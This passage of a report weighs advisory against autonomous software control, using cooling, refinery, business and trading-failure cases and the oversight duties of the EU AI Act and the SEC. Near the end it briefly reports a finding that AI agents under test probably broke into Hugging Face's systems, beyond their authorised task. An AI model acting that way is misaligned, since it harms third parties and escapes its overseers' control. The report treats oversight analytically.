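| Units run by the software | Reduction in room A | Reduction in room B |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 15–18% | 14% |
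| Six | 16% | 14% |
| All | 16–21% | 16–20% |

The software achieved most of the reduction while controlling only four units, so partial control can be worthwhile even when settings are coupled. The other units' PID controllers still responded to changing conditions, whereas a setting may stay fixed if an operator rejects advice to change it. In separate three-hour tests, efficiency rose as the software took over more units.

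The comparison for all units is weaker than the comparison for four because the PID results come from May and the results for all units from September to November, although Zhan and colleagues chose periods with similar server loads. In a longer test in room B, the software ran four units for 14 days and the PID controllers ran them for the next 14. Energy use was lower under the software at every level of server load. Over more than 2,000 hours of operation, the researchers observed no breach of the temperature limits.

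The reported savings also count only the energy used by the cooling units, not the chillers and pumps. The software tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves slightly. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan at 90% speed uses about 27% less power. Two fans at half speed can move roughly as much air as one at full speed using a quarter of the power, which may be why Google's operators learned to spread the load. But using more cold water makes the chillers and pumps work harder. Zhan and colleagues expect this extra energy use to be small. A company that took part in the research also helped fund it.

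The test compared autonomous software with conventional controllers and had no group of operators who received advice. It still suggests that an owner could introduce autonomy by limiting how much equipment the software controls instead of requiring approval for every action.

### Smaller buildings and faster cooling

A field test in a house shows that software can save energy without reinforcement learning. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of control software with keeping the house at a constant temperature setting. Model predictive control, which uses a model of the building to plan several steps ahead, saved 18.1% of the heat pump's energy after adjustment for weather (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%). Reinforcement learning saved 20.9% (2.6% to 38.3%).

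The intervals overlap so much that the test can't show which method saves more. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning would take about a third less engineering work to install in another house. But they had trouble starting it safely and found mismatches between its model and the real house.

Cooling for AI computing may be a clearer case for direct control, because thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds. In a press release, the cooling-software company Phaidra (2026) says that conventional controllers respond three to five minutes late because they react only after the coolant warms up. Its software monitors the servers' power use instead and starts cooling in under ten seconds. The company claims that in live tests this reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned PID controllers.

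If an operator took even one minute to approve each change, much of that advantage would disappear. But the company is reporting on its own product, and the new software both learns and has an earlier warning signal, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. A simple controller given the same power readings might achieve much of the improvement.

### Optimising a process plant

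In a process plant such as an oil refinery, simple controllers hold individual flows and temperatures at their targets, and an advanced controller coordinates many of these simple controllers. Real-time optimisation software sits above both and calculates which targets should earn the most profit. The software typically waits at least 30 minutes to two hours between calculations for a unit that separates crude oil into products such as petrol and diesel.

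An open-loop optimiser is an advisory system that shows its targets to operators, who decide whether to enter them. A closed-loop optimiser writes its targets directly to the advanced controller. An engineer interviewed in Control's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants* says that open-loop systems "hardly ever provide sustained economic benefits".

This is a practitioner's opinion, and there seem to be no peer-reviewed studies of how often operators enter the targets or how long they keep doing so. A more likely explanation than review delay is that operators gradually stop entering targets when each update takes work and brings no visible benefit. Delay alone probably doesn't account for the problem, because if the software recalculates its targets every 90 minutes and an operator takes 15 minutes to enter them, the plant still runs on the latest targets five sixths of the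 time.

### A refinery optimiser that chased noise

An optimiser that writes its targets directly to the controller may still produce targets that aren't worth using. *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* (2016), a peer-reviewed study, examined closed-loop optimisers on crude oil units at two Brazilian refineries. Most of the results come from one optimiser, which ran 1,000 times in three months.

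Each run had four steps:

- check that the plant has settled
- adjust a mathematical model of the plant to match recent measurements
- use the model to find the most profitable targets
- send the targets to the advanced controller

The first step matters because the model describes the plant only after it has settled. Suppose a change will eventually raise output by 10 units but has raised it by only 6 after an hour. If the software treats the plant as settled then, it will underestimate the effect of the change and may make too large a change next time.

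The refinery's software had an adjustable tolerance, and with the values users chose, it classified the plant as settled almost all the time. The original statistical test, without the tolerance, almost never did. The researchers found periods when the software had treated a changing plant as settled.

The second step also failed often, with the software fitting its model to the measurements in only 59.7% of runs. Even when the fit succeeded, the estimates of the crude oil's properties often changed by as much as 20% from one run to the next. The refinery changed its crude only about once a week, so much of this variation was probably noise.

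Half of the successful runs predicted a profit increase of no more than about 0.01%. The profit that the software calculated at the start of its next run was usually lower than predicted, but profit may still have risen. For example, it could have risen from 100 to 100.005 when the software had predicted 100.01. Both the predicted and the later profit figures come from the software's own model, not from the refinery's accounts.

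The optimiser may still have been valuable even though the predicted gain per run was tiny, because earlier runs may already have moved the plant close to its best operating point. To measure the full benefit, the refinery would have to switch the software off for a while. But if the predictions were right, operators who entered new targets once a day might lose very little compared with automatic updates every hour or two. They could then get nearly the same result by following advice, with much less work than Google's operators had to do.

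The study warns that applying changes caused by noise could reduce profit, and recommends checking whether a predicted improvement is statistically meaningful. An optimiser could then withhold any change too small to distinguish from noise. This would also help an advisory system, because operators would receive fewer recommendations and have better reason to follow them.

### Suppliers' claims about closed-loop plants

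Suppliers describe newer systems more favourably. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Improving Delayed Coker Unit Margin* (2026), distributed by the supplier KBC, describes an optimiser at the SATORP refinery in Saudi Arabia that runs without manual intervention. The article claims that direct communication between the control systems reduces operators' manual work. This agrees with the experience of Google's operators but isn't independent evidence of higher profit.

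*Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, describes reinforcement-learning software from Imubit that can optimise refinery units every few minutes. Peer-reviewed reports of reinforcement learning running a full-scale refinery or chemical plant seem to be lacking. The nearest example may be a gas-turbine controller that Siemens Energy and Dubai's utility DEWA developed in 2019. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) includes it among real-world deployments, but a list of deployments doesn't measure their benefits.

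PTQ also describes introducing such controllers in advisory mode, so that operators can compare the recommendations with their own judgement before the software takes control. A plant that did this could run the missing comparison between advice and autonomy. Once the operators knew the system well, the plant could choose at random each week whether they enter the targets with the software's advice or the software writes them directly. It would need to discard the first hours after each switch, as Luo and colleagues did, keep the software's version and limits the same in both arrangements, record which targets the operators entered, and count the hours operators and engineers spent on each arrangement.

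## Company case studies, failures and legal duties of oversight

Few companies have run a controlled comparison of advisory and autonomous systems, but many can describe what happened when they gave software more autonomy. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, collects 51 such cases. The median productivity gain was 71% where people reviewed only exceptions and 30% where they approved every output.

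### Fifty-one successful projects

The cases came from 41 organisations in seven countries. Pereira and colleagues interviewed executives and project leaders for at least an hour per company, and also used internal documents the companies supplied. They chose only projects that had moved beyond the pilot stage, had been in regular use for at least three months and had produced measurable value. The companies reported most of the results themselves and are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the figures.

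Under exception review (AE), the software handled at least 80% of the work alone, and people reviewed exceptions or a sample of no more than 20%. Under approval (HA), a person checked every output before anyone acted on it. A second classification of the cases shows roughly how many there were of each kind.

| How the software worked | Share of cases | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks of several steps without a person | 20% | 71% |
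| Did over 80% of the work, with people reviewing exceptions or final outputs | 34% | 40% |
| Worked with a person, who reviewed or approved each output | 46% | 22% |

These shares correspond to about 10, 17 and 23 cases, so each median comes from a small group. The middle row also closely resembles exception review, but its median is 40%. If the exception-review group had combined the first two rows, its median would normally fall between 40% and 71%. The size of the headline gap therefore depends partly on how the researchers sorted the cases.

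The median also depends on what each company counted as a gain. At one company, a six-person security team had been handling about 1,500 alerts a month, and with the software the equivalent of 1.5 people handled 40,000. This can be counted as a 75% reduction in staff time or a roughly hundredfold increase in alerts per person. Other companies reported hours saved, enquiries resolved or costs avoided, and a median across such different measures is hard to interpret.

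### Why successes can't settle the question

Pereira and colleagues warn that the tasks under exception review differed from those under approval. Companies typically used exception review for frequent tasks with errors they could fix, such as answering customers' questions, and kept approval for regulated or high-stakes work. For example, the law required a doctor to approve every clinical note.

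Their averages for different kinds of work suggest that the task matters a great deal. With exception review, the gain was 90% in IT operations but only 50% in insurance claims processing. With approval, the gains in field service (80%) and clinical documentation (66%) were both larger than the gain in claims processing with exception review.

Some of the gap would appear even if the tasks were identical, because reviewing takes time. If reviewing an output takes a fraction *r* of the time needed to do the task by hand, and people review a fraction *e* of the outputs, the share of staff time saved is 1 − *er*. If *r* is 0.7, reviewing every output saves 30%, and reviewing a tenth of them saves 93%.

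A count of hours saved always makes removing approval look like an improvement, because it leaves out the cost of errors that nobody catches. One logistics company in the sample cut its invoice staff from seven to two, using software that was 85% accurate. It received more than 100,000 invoices a year, so if the accuracy figure refers to whole invoices, about 15,000 a year contained a mistake. The remaining staff may catch most of them.

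The larger problem is that the sample contains only successes. Suppose 100 companies remove approval, and 30 of them gain 70% each while the other 70 lose 40% each, for an average loss of 7%. Another 100 companies keep approval, and 80 of them gain 30% each while the other 20 lose 5% each, for an average gain of 23%. A researcher who interviewed only the successful companies would find gains of 70% without approval and 30% with it, although keeping approval was better on average.

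Failure is common, since 61% of the successful projects followed at least one failed attempt. Pereira and colleagues asked about those attempts, but their sample doesn't include companies that failed and gave up. They acknowledge this bias but still conclude that, for frequent tasks with recoverable errors, organisations that gave AI more autonomy "achieved dramatically better results". This is true of the sample, but it doesn't show that the autonomy caused the results.

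In one case, a supermarket chain with about 25 stores replaced its human buyer with software that forecast demand and decided what to order, when and from which supplier. The operation was slow and involved many linked decisions. Waste fell by 40%, empty shelves fell by 80%, and the chain's profit margin before interest, tax and depreciation doubled.

This compares A with H at best, because someone may have approved the orders. Pereira and colleagues describe the system as fully autonomous, but they quote the project lead as saying both that it buys and that it tells staff what to buy.

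### Zillow's home-buying business

Well-known failures are an equally selective sample, because journalists and regulators investigate the expensive ones. But these failures are often better documented than anonymous successes.

The American property website Zillow ran a business called Zillow Offers, which bought, renovated and resold homes. Zillow Group (2021) announced in November 2021 that it would close the business because home prices had proved much harder to forecast than it had expected.

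In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Its inventory grew by about 6,600 homes in three months, and at that quarter's rate of sales, the extra homes alone would have taken more than six months to sell. Zillow would have bought thousands more homes before finding out what many of these were worth.

Zillow Group reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million that quarter, or about $31,000 for each home it had bought, because it no longer expected to recover what it had paid. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. These were presumably homes it had already agreed to buy, since National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that it had stopped signing new contracts in October because of a backlog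 of renovations. They resemble the goods on order in the beer game, which keep arriving after a player realises the warehouse is full.

The Zillow segment that included Zillow Offers lost $539 million before tax in the first nine months of 2021. The Real Deal (2022) put the home-buying business's loss at $880 million and the average loss per home sold at about $25,000 before interest.

### Forecasts, overrides and volume

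The forecasts were probably part of the problem. The business had contributed to a record profit early in 2021, and Fortune (2022) reports that Zillow then sped up its buying. By spring the market had overheated and the algorithm was predicting prices poorly. In a rising market, a company that pays too much can still make money on resale, so the early profits were poor evidence that Zillow's offers had been sound.

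A company that buys homes can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose two homes are each worth $400,000, and the company's software values one at $380,000 and the other at $420,000. If the company offers those amounts, the first owner will probably refuse and the second will accept. The software's average error is zero, but the company has overpaid by $20,000 for the only home it bought.

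Errors of that size are realistic. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives the median error of its public price estimates as 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for other homes. On a $400,000 home, those errors come to $10,600 and about $29,000. Zillow Offers also had to predict prices several months ahead, which is harder than estimating the current price.

Investors who sued Zillow blame people more than software. *Jaeger v. Zillow* (2024), a court order in their case, sets out the allegations. Zillow originally based its offers on an algorithm and the judgement of pricing analysts. After falling behind competitors, it launched "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster and began adding systematic "overlays" to its prices. The overlays allegedly raised offers 4% to 8% above the algorithm's recommendations, according to Midpage's case summary, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*.

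If that is true, the overlays could account for much of the loss. When the business closed, Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. An extra 4% to 8% on that price is $16,000 to $32,000, and the average loss per home was about $25,000. The comparison is rough because Zillow may not have applied the overlays to every home.

The court order doesn't decide whether these allegations are true. The investors also allege that in February 2021 Zillow began making initial offers in some markets without a pricing expert. Zillow may therefore have removed human judgement about individual homes while managers overrode the software's prices in general. The case doesn't support blaming only an uncontrolled algorithm or only people who overrode good advice.

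Zillow could feasibly have had a person approve each purchase. It bought about 105 homes a day in the third quarter, so at half an hour per home, the reviews would have taken about seven people. Local analysts might have spotted a damp basement or a noisy road, but they would have had no better evidence than the software about prices six months later. Managers who wanted more homes could also have pressed them to approve higher offers.

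A limit on total purchases might have helped more. If Zillow had bought no more than 1.5 homes for each one it sold, it would have bought about 4,500 in that quarter instead of 9,680. At the same average write-down per home, this would have avoided about $160 million of the $304 million write-down. This ratio is invented in hindsight, and a growing business has to buy more than it sells for a while. But such a limit doesn't require an accurate price forecast, and it would slow buying when unsold homes build up, before the losses appear.

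Managers who take over after a bad forecast still have to rely on another forecast, and Zillow's revised forecasts were too pessimistic. The Real Deal reports that the company sold its remaining homes faster and at smaller losses than it had expected, and Zillow Group attributed part of its better fourth-quarter results to the lower losses.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Zillow's losses built up over months, but a software error that lasted 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

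Knight's software received customers' orders for shares and split them into smaller orders, which it sent to the stock exchanges. In late July a technician installed a new version on seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new version reused a signal that had once switched this code on, so customers' orders reactivated it when the market opened.

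The old code originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old code. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders. It produced over four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 a second.

Nobody could have approved those trades one by one. A person could have checked the 212 customer orders, but that wouldn't have helped, because the orders were correct. The error arose afterwards, when the software turned them into trades.

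Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the disabled code, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

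Staff then made the problem worse while trying to find its cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run the old code as well. This is an extreme example of the takeover problem that Bainbridge described.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. An automatic stop at the limit, like the one in Google's cooling software, could have prevented almost all of the loss even if no one knew the cause.

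Knight's software followed fixed instructions and did not learn or plan, so the case is weak evidence of how well modern software makes decisions. It does show that seeing results immediately isn't enough if people need 45 minutes to work out what they mean. More capable software also needs firm limits. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that AI agents it was testing had probably broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, an action outside their authorised task.

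### What the law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and some AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment. Software that orders stock for a shop would generally fall outside this class.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and guard against trusting it too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and stop the system safely. The degree of oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight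 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this creates a general duty to approve each action. Autonomous systems and exception review can both comply if the people supervising them can actually intervene. The Act requires approval only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, in which case at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The drafters evidently chose not to require prior approval elsewhere.

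The Act also sets no target for how often people should override a system, as the outsourcing company Stealth Agents points out. A target would be hard to justify, because a low override rate could mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking it.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as energy supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws.

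The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. It requires controls to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

| | Article 14 of the AI Act | SEC market access rule |
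|---|---|---|
| Applies to | High-risk AI systems | Brokers with direct access to exchanges |
| Main safeguard | People who can understand, override and stop the system | Controls that block orders before they reach the market |
| Approval of each action | Only for remote identification of people | Not required |
| Responsible person | Trained overseers with authority to act | Chief executive, who certifies the controls |

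The SEC found that Knight had broken this rule. Knight's staff could have disconnected the trading software, which is roughly the power Article 14 protects. But they had no clear guidance on when to do so, and the software traded faster than they could diagnose the fault. The power to stop the system would have been much more useful combined with a limit that stopped it automatically.

In slow operations, stopping a system may not reverse what it has already done. Zillow could stop making offers in October, but it still had thousands of homes to sell and others it had agreed to buy.
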